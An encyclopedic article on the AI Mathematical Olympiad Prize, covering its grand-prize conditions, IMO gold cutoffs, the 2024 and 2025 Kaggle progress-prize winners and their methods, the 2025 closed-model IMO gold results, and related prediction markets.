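# The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize: XTX Markets' $10 million fund for open models that reach IMO gold

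## How the prize was set up and what it requires

The Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) is a $10 million fund for publicly shared AI models that can solve competition mathematics. XTX Markets, a trading firm based in London, launched it on 27 November 2023. Half of the money is a grand prize of $5 million for the first publicly shared model to perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students. The other half, up to $5 million, goes to progress prizes, which are contests with easier problems on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

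In its launch announcement, XTX Markets (2023) spoke of accelerating progress "beyond large language models like ChatGPT" towards models that reason mathematically, and suggested that the prize "could represent a new Turing Test". The winners in 2024 and 2025 all used large language models. In support of the announcement's claims, Geoff Smith, a former president of the IMO, wrote in it that imitating human conversation works best where people have already put a large body of relevant text on the internet, and that imitating a mathematician engaged in abstract reasoning is far more demanding. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, argued for openness in a statement published in Electronic Specifier's *$10 million artificial intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize*. He expected publicly available research to bring "faster and more efficient progress".

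XTX appointed an advisory committee to help design the competitions. XTX Markets' *AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members* (2024) lists Gowers and Smith, along with another Fields medallist, Terence Tao; Po-Shen Loh, who had coached the US olympiad team; and the AI researcher Dan Roberts. Five more members joined in April, according to XTX Markets' *$10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize appoints further advisory committee members* (2024). They included D. Sculley, the head of Kaggle; Peter J. Liu of Google DeepMind; and Kevin Buzzard and Leonardo de Moura, who were both closely involved with computer-checked proof.

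### The Olympiad as a yardstick

The IMO began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams of up to six students from more than 110. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may not use calculators. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Solutions must be complete proofs, so a correct answer without an argument does not earn full marks, but a good partial argument can earn some. Team leaders and coordinators from the host organisation assess each script separately, then meet to agree on a score.

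No fixed score earns a gold medal. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), the jury of team leaders decides the medals after the marking. Normally no more than half of the contestants get a medal, with golds, silvers and bronzes in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of the field. Contestants with equal totals get equal medals, so the jury can only set the gold cutoff between one whole score and the next. Joseph Myers compares four decades of these decisions in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (2026). He counts 72 golds in 2025, when a strict sixth of the medals would have been about 53, and 55 golds in 2026.

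As a result, the cut-off varies considerably from year to year. Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?*, a prediction-market page that takes its figures from the official results, lists 31 points in 2020, 24 in 2021, 34 in 2022, 32 in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) gives 29 for 2026. One member of the British team won gold that year with exactly 29 points, from four complete solutions and one point on a fifth problem, whereas gold in 2025 required the equivalent of five complete solutions.

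### The conditions for the grand prize

The grand prize has four conditions, drawn from one sentence at the launch and three "initial design principles" that XTX Markets proposed in *About the Prize*.

The model must reach "a standard equivalent to a gold medal in the IMO". XTX says the prize "runs independently" of the IMO, so the model does not have to compete in the IMO itself. But a separate contest may have no human contestants whose scores could be used to set a gold cut-off, and XTX specified neither a threshold nor a method for setting one. The choice matters because the IMO's own cut-off varies from year to year. A score of 30 would have won gold in 2021, 2024 and 2026, but not in 2020, 2022, 2023 or 2025.

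The model must reach IMO gold in "an AIMO approved competition". A private run on the IMO problems does not meet this condition, however high the score, even if the IMO's own coordinators mark the results. At the launch, XTX promised the entry criteria "in due course".

Models must take in problems "in the same format as human contestants" and produce readable solutions that an expert panel can grade "using standard Olympiad criteria". In practice, this means that both problems and solutions are written in ordinary mathematical prose, and that the solutions include proofs. The principles contain no limit on solution length, working time or computing power.

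Finally, the developer has to share the model. XTX wrote that winners must have "adhered to the AIMO public sharing protocol" by the time they receive the prize, so a team could apparently enter with a secret model and publish it after winning. These principles don't define the protocol. The closest thing to a definition is in the terms of the first progress prize, for which XTX Markets (2024) required "open publication of the teams' code, methodology, data, and model parameters". Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training.

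Even that list doesn't settle how to treat a model built on another developer's open-weight model. Many developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without publishing the training data. A team that trains such a model further can publish its own data but not the original developer's. Whether the result counts as publicly shared depends on whether "data" includes the data used to train the original model. A fully open model, with public parameters, training data and code, avoids this problem. In June 2026 the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest only for models from fully open families.

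In February 2024, XTX Markets published an FAQ about the prize among its *Updates*, warning that most of the answers were likely to be "provisional and subject to refinement".

### The launch-week debate, and an earlier challenge

Users of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, noticed the gaps within hours. David Renshaw (2023) started a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, and welcomed the requirement that models be public. Jason Rute, who researches AI for theorem proving, asked what the sharing protocol was, what a team had to do to enter, and how much computing power it could use. He also hoped that the criteria would not be too onerous, because a technology company might build a system that wins gold and publish it in *Nature*, "but it doesn't count since it relies on proprietary components". Other teams would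 then spend the next year rushing to reproduce the result in public for the money. He added that this might also be fine, since the progress was what mattered.

"That sounds like a good outcome to me," Renshaw answered. The two reactions reflect different views of the prize's purpose. Disqualifying the first machine to reach gold looks perverse if the aim is to get there as early as possible. If the aim is to make that ability publicly available, a closed success does no harm and may help by showing other teams that the target is within reach. The wording of the grand prize favours Renshaw's reading. Closed systems reached gold-level scores in 2025, within two years of Rute describing that possibility.

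Rute also worried that so large a sum would make research less open. Teams afraid of losing the race might stop publishing their partial results, and he wondered whether releases such as Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, would end. Buzzard, who had not yet joined the committee, replied that current and former DeepMind staff had told him such suppression was already common. The progress prizes encourage openness to some extent, because a team has to publish its work to collect the money, though it can keep everything private until the contest closes.

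The two men also argued over the Netflix Prize, an older contest for predicting film ratings, which Rute remembered as having produced a hodgepodge of combined models with little general value. Renshaw's reply was that Netflix had rewarded whoever beat the other entrants, whereas here there was "a concrete endpoint". A team that only has to match a human standard has less reason to bolt on a hundred extra components for the last one per cent. Rute came round to this. It holds for the grand prize, but less well for the progress prizes, which do rank teams against each other. (Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research, who joined the advisers the following April, had helped to organise the team that came second in the Netflix Prize.)

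The length of proofs was a more practical problem. Miroslav Olšák pointed out that a program can write far more in four and a half hours than any student, and that under normal IMO rules a correct solution of any length should pass. Myers, who had discussed the prize briefly with XTX a few weeks before, thought the rules would need a length limit so that markers did not face "1000-page claimed proofs". He suggested paying the markers to handle proofs that were merely tedious, such as twenty pages of algebra.

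Much of the thread compared the new prize with the IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier proposal for an AI that wins IMO gold. Its organisers wanted to remove all human judgement from the marking. Under its draft rules, the AI receives each problem written in Lean and must return a Lean proof that the software can check within ten minutes. There is no partial credit. The AI has the same time as a student, four and a half hours for three problems, with no other limit on computing power and no internet access. The AI's makers must also release it as open-source software before the first day of the IMO, which is stricter than requiring publication by the time of an award.

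A machine can check a formal proof, which removes concerns about length and about biased or tired markers. But someone first has to translate the problem into formal language, and Buzzard doubted that this was always possible. Two of the three problems on the first day of the 2023 IMO asked contestants to determine a set, such as all the numbers with a certain property, rather than prove a given statement. He had never worked out how to put such a question formally, because "the set of all numbers with this property" is correct but useless, and a proof checker cannot distinguish it from a description a mathematician would accept. Olšák proposed letting people check the answer and a computer check the proof. Buzzard preferred to ask for a solution in natural language, as the AIMO Prize does.

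This choice does not rule out using Lean. Both Renshaw and Rute thought that formal proof might still be the best way to win, using a system that works in Lean internally and then writes its solution in prose. Rute's own main complaint about the Grand Challenge was that it had no way to measure or reward partial progress, and he thought the new prize was clearly better in this respect.

### How the progress prizes work

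The first progress prize opened on Kaggle on 1 April 2024 and closed on 27 June. Its problems were at the level of intermediate high-school competitions, below IMO difficulty, and only the final answer counted. According to *Data Understanding*, a participant's notes from that April, each answer was a non-negative integer, which the program reported as its remainder after division by 1000. A computer can mark such answers instantly, and a blind guess has about one chance in a thousand of being right. The problems were text with formulas in LaTeX, the standard typesetting code for mathematics, and had no diagrams.

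The organisers released only ten sample problems. One of them is to find the sum of the only increasing geometric sequence of five two-digit integers. The sequence is 16, 24, 36, 54, 81 and the answer is 211. A program gets the point for the right answer, even if it tried every possibility or guessed. At the IMO, a contestant would also have to prove that no other sequence exists. A progress prize therefore measures something narrower than the grand prize, and a high score in it is only indirect evidence of how a model would do at the grand prize.

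Kaggle keeps the test problems hidden, in two sets of 50. Scores on one set appear on a public leaderboard during the contest. Scores on the other set decide the winners through a private leaderboard, so a team gains nothing by adjusting its program to suit the public problems. Teams submit their programs, and Kaggle runs them on its own machines with fixed hardware and a time limit. A rich entrant can still spend more on training, but can't buy more computing power for solving the test problems.

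The pool for the first round was $1.048 million. XTX Markets set aside $253,952 of this for the top five teams on the private leaderboard, provided they met minimum standards. The remaining $794,000 or so was for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both leaderboards, and would roll over into the next year's pool if no team did. *Data Understanding*, in which a participant described the rules, gives the leading public score at the time as 20 out of 50.

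Accounts of these contests often use the terms majority voting and pass@N. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can produce many different solutions to the same problem. Majority voting means sampling a number of solutions and submitting the most common final answer. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is right, whether or not the team would have chosen it. Pass@N can be much higher than the share of problems that majority voting gets right. For example, if a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 64 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent. But majority voting will usually fail on that problem if a particular wrong answer turns up 10 per cent of the time. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, which is difficult with proofs because two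 correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly any sentences.

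## The first two progress prizes: Numina in 2024 and NVIDIA's NemoSkills in 2025

The first progress prize drew 1,161 teams. A group called Numina won it by solving 29 of the 50 problems on the private leaderboard. Terence Tao presented the $131,072 award at the IMO in Bath in July 2024, according to PR Newswire's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). Five founders, inspired by the AIMO Prize, had set up Numina in late 2023 to build open models and datasets for mathematics. Two engineers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, joined them in early 2024 to help with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples.

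The difficulty of the problems was between that of the AMC 12 and the AIME, the first two contests used to select the US olympiad team.

### Numina's system

Hugging Face's *How NuminaMath Won the 1st AIMO Progress Prize* recounts that Numina started from DeepSeekMath-Base 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on a large amount of mathematical text. The rules allowed only open-weight models released before 23 February 2024. The team tried several larger models, but they ran slowly on Kaggle's machines, and DeepSeek's mathematical training made the small model hard to beat.

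In the first stage of fine-tuning, the team used several hundred thousand problems with solutions written out step by step, a format called chain of thought. The problems ranged from Chinese school exercises to olympiad questions, and most came from PDFs of exam papers or from discussion forums. The team converted the PDFs to text, split it into problem-solution pairs, translated these into English and rewrote the solutions in a uniform format. A model with only this training has to do all its arithmetic in prose. Its best score on the public leaderboard was only 8/50, even with a majority vote over 32 solutions.

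The second stage taught the model tool-integrated reasoning, in which the model writes some reasoning and a short Python program, a computer runs the program, and the model continues from the output. The team chose about 60,000 problems with numerical answers and had GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, write solutions in this style for the open model to learn from. They discarded every solution whose final answer disagreed with the known one, and repeated the process three times. Training took ten hours on eight H100 GPUs, processors that AI companies commonly used for this work.

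On Kaggle the program had up to nine hours for the 50 problems, or just under 11 minutes each, on either one P100 GPU or two T4s, both older and weaker chips. For each problem it started 48 solutions in parallel. Whenever a solution reached the end of a block of Python, the program ran the code and pasted the output underneath, including any error message. The model then continued writing, so it could fix a bug or use the result. This cycle could repeat up to four times. The program then dropped any solution that had produced nothing usable and submitted the most common answer among the rest. The team found that more solutions or more cycles did not raise the score.

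Running code made a large difference. An intermediate version, trained on solutions with a single program each, scored 16/50 on the public leaderboard, twice the score of the prose-only model. The final version scored 29 on both leaderboards. According to Numina's model card, the prose-only model solved one of the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the tool-using model solved ten, each with a vote over 64 solutions. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the code itself. When it gave a single answer instead of voting, the tool-using model solved only five. Numina also warns in the card that the model often fails on AIME and olympiad-level problems and struggles with geometry.

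The team also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but Hugging Face reports no significant gain from it. Within months, models that other developers had trained this way were transforming the second contest.

### A problem from the second contest

The second progress prize opened on Kaggle in October 2024 with problems at the level of national olympiads. In the Lean forum thread *2nd AIMO Progress Prize*, Rute (2024) relayed the organisers' promise that the new problems would be "AI hard", requiring reasoning rather than brute-force calculation or guesswork. Answers were again whole numbers from 0 to 999. The organisers published ten of the 110 problems for reference and split the rest between the two leaderboards.

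In the last of the ten problems, Alice writes the whole numbers from 1 to *n* on a board, where *n* is at least 11, and Bob erases ten of them. The mean of the remaining numbers is 3000/37. The task is to find the remainder when *n* × *S* is divided by 997, where *S* is the sum of the erased numbers.

Bob leaves *n* − 10 numbers, so their sum is (*n* − 10) × 3000/37. This has to be a whole number, and 3000 and 37 have no common factor, so 37 must divide *n* − 10. If Bob erases the ten largest numbers, the mean of the rest is (*n* − 9)/2. If he erases the ten smallest, it is (*n* + 11)/2. The actual mean, about 81.08, must lie between these two values, so *n* is between 152 and 171. Then *n* − 10 is between 142 and 161, and the only multiple of 37 in that range is 148, so *n* is 158. The numbers left on the board add up to 148 × 3000/37 = 12,000, the numbers from 1 to 158 add up to 12,561,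 and *S* is the difference, 561. The product 158 × 561 is 88,638, which leaves a remainder of 902.

A program that tried every way of erasing ten numbers from 158 would have to check about 2 × 10¹⁵ cases, far too many for the time available. But only the sum of the erased numbers matters, and ten different numbers between 1 and *n* can have any sum from 55 to 10*n* − 45. Using this fact, the model can write a loop that computes *S* for each value of *n* and checks whether it is in that range. The loop finds 158 immediately, and the model doesn't have to do long multiplication in prose.

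Alex Meiburg, replying in Rute's thread, thought that most of the ten problems were like this and needed some insight "before writing your for loop". He named two exceptions. In one, three airlines fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days, and the task is to find the longest flight-free stretch that must occur whatever days they start on. A program can try all 12,000 relative starting days over the 600-day cycle. That takes about 7 million steps, which Tao agreed was feasible, and gives the answer, 79, without any insight. Meiburg named the other exception by mistake, having misread a number with about 10²⁰²⁴ digits as one with 2024.

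### What NemoSkills ran on Kaggle

More than 2,200 teams entered. NemoSkills, a team of seven employees of the chip maker NVIDIA, won with 34/50 on the private leaderboard and 33 on the public one. They directed their $262,144 prize to the company's charitable foundation, according to NVIDIA's *Math Test?*.

While the second contest was running, developers began to release open-weight reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, trying approaches, checking them and abandoning those that fail. DeepSeek-R1 was among the strongest but was far too large for Kaggle's machines, so NemoSkills trained a smaller model on its output, a method called distillation. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2.2 million solutions that DeepSeek-R1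 had written.

Teaching the model to use code was harder than it had been for Numina. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, did not produce tool-integrated solutions however the team prompted them. The team suspected that intensive training on reasoning had left them unable to change the format of their solutions. So it turned to LIMO-Qwen-32B, a model that had learned to reason from a small number of examples and still followed instructions well. This model wrote 1.2 million solutions, but much of their code only repeated calculations already done in the prose. The team had another model judge whether each block of code produced something new and whether a few lines of reasoning could have replaced it. This and other filters, such as one that removed wrong answers, left only 15,000 solutions.

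The team fine-tuned the model briefly on these 15,000 solutions, then averaged its parameters from before and after this step, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. On a test set of 256 recent competition problems, with 16 votes each, the merged model solved 69.1 per cent, against 62.9 for the earlier, prose-only version and 66.8 for the later, tool-using one. It also wrote shorter solutions than the tool-using version and ran code less than once per solution on average, compared with 2.7 times.

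Kaggle allowed five hours on four L4 GPUs and presented the problems one at a time, so much of the team's work went into speed:

- It stored the model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16, which raised the output from 210 to 310 tokens (word fragments) per second with no loss of accuracy. Four-bit storage was faster still but cost about ten percentage points on AIME 2024.
- It added a small auxiliary network that guesses the next three tokens for the main model to check. All three guesses were right about 65 per cent of the time, and the speed rose to 554 tokens per second.
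- It stopped early. If the first four or five solutions in a batch agreed on an answer, the system cancelled the others and moved on.
- It saved the time left over from easy problems. Each problem had 350 seconds, plus up to 210 more from the savings.

Near the end of the contest the team had a much better model by its own tests, but could not get a high score with it. Moshkov and colleagues offer several explanations. The newer model wrote about 10 per cent more tokens per solution, which did no harm in tests with a fixed token budget but used up time that the Kaggle system needed for hard problems. The team could submit only once a day, and scores varied so much between submissions that it was hard to tell which changes helped. They also tried a 7-billion-parameter model, which matched or beat the winning one on most of their benchmarks but did no better on Kaggle. They suggest that small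 models may fail on a few especially hard problems, which an average score would hide.

### What the paper added

After the contest, NemoSkills released the OpenMath-Nemotron models, which were trained on much more data. The team collected 540,000 problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, where olympiad students discuss mathematics, and published them with 3.2 million long prose solutions and 1.7 million tool-integrated ones. About 260,000 of the problems originally asked for proofs, and a language model rewrote them as questions with a final answer. For these, and for another 90,000 whose answers the team could not extract, the team treated the most common answer among the generated solutions as correct, so an error that most solutions shared would have gone into the training data. None of this data trained the models to write the complete proofs that the grand prize requires.

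The paper's other main addition is GenSelect, a replacement for simple majority voting. It addresses the points a system loses when it finds a right answer but does not choose it. When the merged Kaggle model generated 16 solutions per problem, at least one was right for 81.3 per cent of the test problems, but majority voting picked the right answer for only 69.1 per cent.

GenSelect has a model compare candidate solutions and choose the best. The system shortens each solution to a summary and puts up to 16 summaries into one prompt. To train models for this task, the team assembled groups of 2 to 16 summaries, with at least one right and one wrong answer in each group, and had QwQ-32B choose the best. The team kept the comparisons in which QwQ-32B chose correctly, about 566,000 in all. The full comparisons could be as long as the solutions themselves, so the team trained its models on condensed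 versions. This greatly reduced the compute needed for selection and lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points.

GenSelect adds little when there are already 64 solutions to vote on. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 70.9 to 72.4 per cent on problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a gain of about three problems in 196, and did not improve on AIME 2024 or 2025. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it rose from 11.5 to 14.1 per cent. Moshkov and colleagues found that the method helps most when there are fewer solutions to choose from. That would have suited Kaggle, where time was short, but they could not fit GenSelect into the time limit, and the winning program used an ordinary vote.

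### Why 29 and 34 are not on one scale

The two winning scores look like a modest improvement of five problems in a year. But almost everything about the test had changed.

| | Numina, 2024 | NemoSkills, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the problems | between AMC 12 and AIME | national olympiad |
| Hardware | one P100 or two T4 GPUs | four L4 GPUs |
| Time for 50 problems | up to 9 hours | 5 hours |
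| Starting model | DeepSeekMath-Base 7B | Qwen2.5-14B-Base |
| Private leaderboard | 29/50 | 34/50 |
| AIME 2024, vote over 64 solutions | 10/30 | 26/30 |

The last row is a better measure of progress, because both models attempted the same problems with the same number of votes. AIME 2024 may favour the later model, since NemoSkills took its training problems from a forum that discusses such contests, although the team removed close matches to well-known benchmarks. On AIME 2025, the later model solved 22 of 30 problems.

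The problems in the second contest were also much harder. Numina had published its model months earlier, yet by late November 2024 the best public score had been stuck at 10/50 for weeks. Then Alibaba released a preview of QwQ-32B, the organisers allowed it despite the cut-off date for models, and the top score rose to 18 and then to 20 within two days. In January 2025 it rose from 25 to 27 after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Rute wondered whether all the major progress would come from large laboratories releasing models, with contestants making only small adjustments. NemoSkills' final public score was six points above the January high, so its own data and engineering probably helped, though it too depended on DeepSeek-R1.

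Luck also affects scores on 50 problems. A system that solves 60 per cent of such problems on average would miss its expected score of 30 by more than three problems about a third of the time, because some sets suit it better than others. Results vary even on a fixed set. One participant in the second contest noted that a program that scored 10 could get 13 to 15 when resubmitted. In the first contest, according to Rute, someone entered another participant's published program unchanged, finished in the top five and declined the prize.

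### The unclaimed money

Neither winner came near 47/50, so under XTX Markets' terms about $794,000 left from the first contest rolled over into the second contest's prize pool. eFinancialCareers reports that the second pool was $2.1 million, about twice the first, and the third was $2.2 million. The third contest again reserved $1,589,248 for a score of 47, a figure from Deleted User 968128's (2025) Lean forum post *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*.

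The winners' prizes were powers of two (Numina's $131,072 is 2¹⁷). If the first pool was 2²⁰ dollars, or $1,048,576, those prizes left $794,624, exactly half of $1,589,248. XTX apparently matched the leftover money to form the reserve for the second contest and, when nobody claimed it, carried the whole amount into the third.

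## Closed systems reach IMO gold in 2025, and why they did not win

Before any AI system scored gold at the IMO, the AIMO Prize organisers measured how far the Kaggle teams were behind a closed model, one whose developer does not release its weights. In March 2025 they tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, on the 50 public-leaderboard problems from the second progress prize, and they published the results that September.

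OpenAI's model scored 43, 46 and 47 at three rising levels of compute. It would have scored 50 if its second-ranked answers had also counted, so it sometimes ranked a right answer below a wrong one. The programs of two Kaggle teams, NemoSkills and imagination-research, each scored 35 on eight H100 GPUs. NemoSkills had scored 33 on the same problems with Kaggle's much weaker hardware, so better chips closed little of the gap. The organisers put OpenAI's lead over NemoSkills at seven points, although OpenAI's score at the lowest level of compute, 43, is eight points above NemoSkills' 35. The two sides' costs were almost certainly unequal, and a stricter test would give them the same budget.

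For 47 of the 50 problems, at least one of the 2,000 or so Kaggle entries had the right answer. That equals o3-preview's best score, but it is more like pass@N, with N at about 2,000, than the score of a single system. With that many entries, even random guesses would often include the right answer. If each entry guessed a whole number from 0 to 999, the chance that at least one was right on a given problem would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent, and together they would get about 43 of the 50 problems right. Real entries don't guess at random, so much of the 47 may reflect real ability. But without the answer key, nobody could have known which entries were right on each problem.

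In *AIMO Remarks*, a July 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Simon Frieder, who manages the prize, argued that open models were "rapidly closing the gap with proprietary systems" on tasks where researchers agree on a benchmark.

All these scores were for final answers. Models were much worse at proofs. The US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO, also took place in March 2025. No model did well on it at first, according to *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

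### Two scores of 35

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. DeepMind's system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which the Gemini model reasons for longer. Both systems solved problems 1 to 5 and scored nothing on problem 6. The cut-off for gold was 35, so losing one more point would have meant silver.

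Because the scores left no margin, it matters who marked the proofs. IMO coordinators marked Google's by the same criteria as students' proofs, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the score. According to a note at the end of Google's announcement, the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the "system, processes, or underlying model". OpenAI arranged its own marking. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then had to agree unanimously on the score, according to Wei's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025).

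OpenAI could perhaps have had official marking too. Noam Brown, another member of its team, said the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to take part in a formal version of the contest, using Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it that option. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (Mowshowitz, 2025) includes Brown's account and a statement from someone involved in the official assessment, who thought OpenAI could have joined if it had asked.

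The official marking was also less orderly than it sounds. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. Coordinators normally use confidential marking schemes and compare marks across scripts. The coordinator does not name the companies, so this may not be how Google got its 35 points.

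Both companies published their proofs, which removes most of the doubt about the scores. A reader who replied to the coordinator checked both systems' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, but complained that OpenAI's solution to problem 4 was roundabout. Epoch AI found no logical gap in any of the solutions.

Nobody outside the companies could check how they had run the models. Both systems worked in ordinary language within the time limits for students, and neither used tools or the internet. Google disclosed that Deep Think explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and combines them. It had also trained this version with reinforcement learning on proofs and multi-step problems, given it a collection of high-quality solutions, and added general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. OpenAI said only that it had used general-purpose reinforcement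 learning and more computing while the model answered. Brown said the model "thinks for hours". Neither company gave the amount of compute in its announcement. Mowshowitz guessed, with 80 per cent confidence, that OpenAI's run had cost more than $1 million.

Terence Tao, who advises the AIMO Prize, illustrated why such details matter by imagining different rules for human teams. A team leader might let six students work on one problem together, steer them away from dead ends, submit only the best of their six solutions, or quietly withdraw if none was good enough. Students who would struggle to win bronze under normal conditions might then reliably reach gold. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest, and that he did not have a particular result in mind.

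### How much was new

Epoch AI argued that the medals showed little about what AI could newly do, because AI could already handle problems as hard as the five it solved, and the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved before. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000. In May, Deep Think had already solved a US olympiad problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof, an earlier Google system that writes formal proofs, had solved an IMO problem rated 40.

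Models already on sale were not far behind. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro four attempts at each problem. For each attempt, the model judged 32 of its own solutions in a knockout tournament and kept the winner. The model solved problem 3, the hardest of the five by Chen's ratings, and earned substantial partial credit on two others. Another team got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve all five problems with extra prompting and no new training, though the prompts suggested induction for the first problem and analytic geometry for the second.

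Problem 1, the easiest for people, fits this argument less well. It concerns the points (*a*, *b*) whose coordinates are positive whole numbers with *a* + *b* at most *n* + 1. These points form a triangle with *n* points along each side. Exactly *n* lines must cover all the points, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

The triangle has 3*n* − 3 points on its boundary. A line that does not run along a side meets the boundary at most twice, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n* of these points, which is too few when *n* is 4 or more. At least one line must therefore run along a side. Removing it leaves a smaller triangle with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to *n* = 3, where a person can check the cases by hand.

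Chen makes this reduction in one sentence. The OpenAI and Google systems proved it with paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition. But none of the publicly available models that MathArena tested solved the problem, so solving it was still an achievement for the two new systems, even if they only needed more time to find a clumsy route.

The better argument for the results is how the systems worked. A year earlier, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 the models read the official problems and wrote proofs in prose within the time limit. Mowshowitz considered this much more important than the medal. Reinforcement learning had worked best where a computer could check a short answer, but a proof takes an expert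 hours to mark. If OpenAI had found a general way to train models on work that is hard to check, the gains would extend well beyond mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus objected that nobody outside OpenAI had yet seen direct evidence that the method was general.

Epoch AI conceded that the systems had made a real advance in reliability, since each produced five complete proofs with only one submission per problem. Wei also said that OpenAI's model, which submitted no solution to problem 6, "knew" it didn't have a correct one. For the AIMO Prize, reliability may matter more than the difficulty of the problems, because an entrant for the grand prize can't rely on majority voting and needs another way to tell good proofs from bad ones.

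The sixth problem also kept the two systems well short of the best students. Twenty-six contestants scored higher than 35, and six of the 630 solved problem 6 completely, according to Marcus, in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*

### The two systems and the grand prize rules

Both systems met the mathematical standard for the grand prize, but neither met the other main requirements.

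| Condition | OpenAI's model | Gemini Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| IMO gold standard | Met: 35/42, marked by three former medallists | Met: 35/42, marked by IMO coordinators |
| Problems as students see them, readable proofs | Met, though the prose was terse and odd | Met |
| AIMO-approved competition | Not met: OpenAI ran its own test | Not met: the IMO's marking did not make it an AIMO contest |
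| Public sharing by the time of the award | Not met: an experimental model, with no release planned for several months | Not met: Google planned access for testers and subscribers, not publication of the weights |

Subscribers to Google's plan can send questions to a model, but Google has not shared the model itself, so they cannot download it, study its parameters or build on it. Either company could in principle have published its model later, but $5 million is a small sum to a large AI company, and publishing would have given the model to its competitors.

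An open model with the same score would not have won that July either. The second progress prize was over and the third had not opened. The AIMO contests so far had also asked only for final answers, so a model could not have used them to show that it wrote proofs at gold level.

XTX Markets was the principal sponsor of the 2025 IMO. Yet the company's *News* list, which continues into 2026, includes no statement about the two results and no award of the grand prize. It does include the launch of the third progress prize, so the company continued its programme. Kevin Buzzard, another of the prize's advisers, did not accept that a machine able to solve IMO problems would be useful in research. He recalled that he had been no help to Cambridge's research mathematicians when he arrived there with his own IMO gold medal.

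### Prediction markets on the prize

Some prediction markets on whether an AI would win IMO gold depended on the AIMO Prize in their small print. According to the summary of *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?*, a market on the exchange Kalshi, it would pay out if an AI won the gold medal before 2026. The contract terms, Kalshi's *IMOAI*, are narrower. They require someone to have won either the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize, both of which oblige the developer to publish the system.

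In spring 2025, a Kalshi contract that pays a dollar was priced at about 30 cents, implying a 30 per cent chance. Manifold, where people bet with play money, had a market that allowed closed systems, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*. When a trader there asked why Manifold was at 70 per cent and the real-money markets were at 30, another replied that the real-money markets were probably about open-source AI. Mowshowitz wrote in July that prediction markets had given gold low odds, but some of the low prices were for the harder task of winning a prize.

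Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to "no" on 29 July, ten days after OpenAI announced its score, because the public could not use the gold-level systems before the contest.

Manifold also had a market on the grand prize itself, *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* before 2026. On 22 July it put the chance at 52 per cent, although it would resolve to yes only if XTX announced a winner. That month, forecasters answering Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a 17 per cent chance to 2025, 32 per cent to 2026, 24 per cent to 2027 and 36 per cent to 2028 or later. These add up to more than 100 because Metaculus collected each forecast separately. Metaculus' lower figure for 2025 was easier to defend, because a winner would have needed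 an open model at gold level, an approved contest that marked proofs and an announcement from XTX, all within little more than five months. XTX announced no winner in 2025, so the answer to Manifold's question was no.

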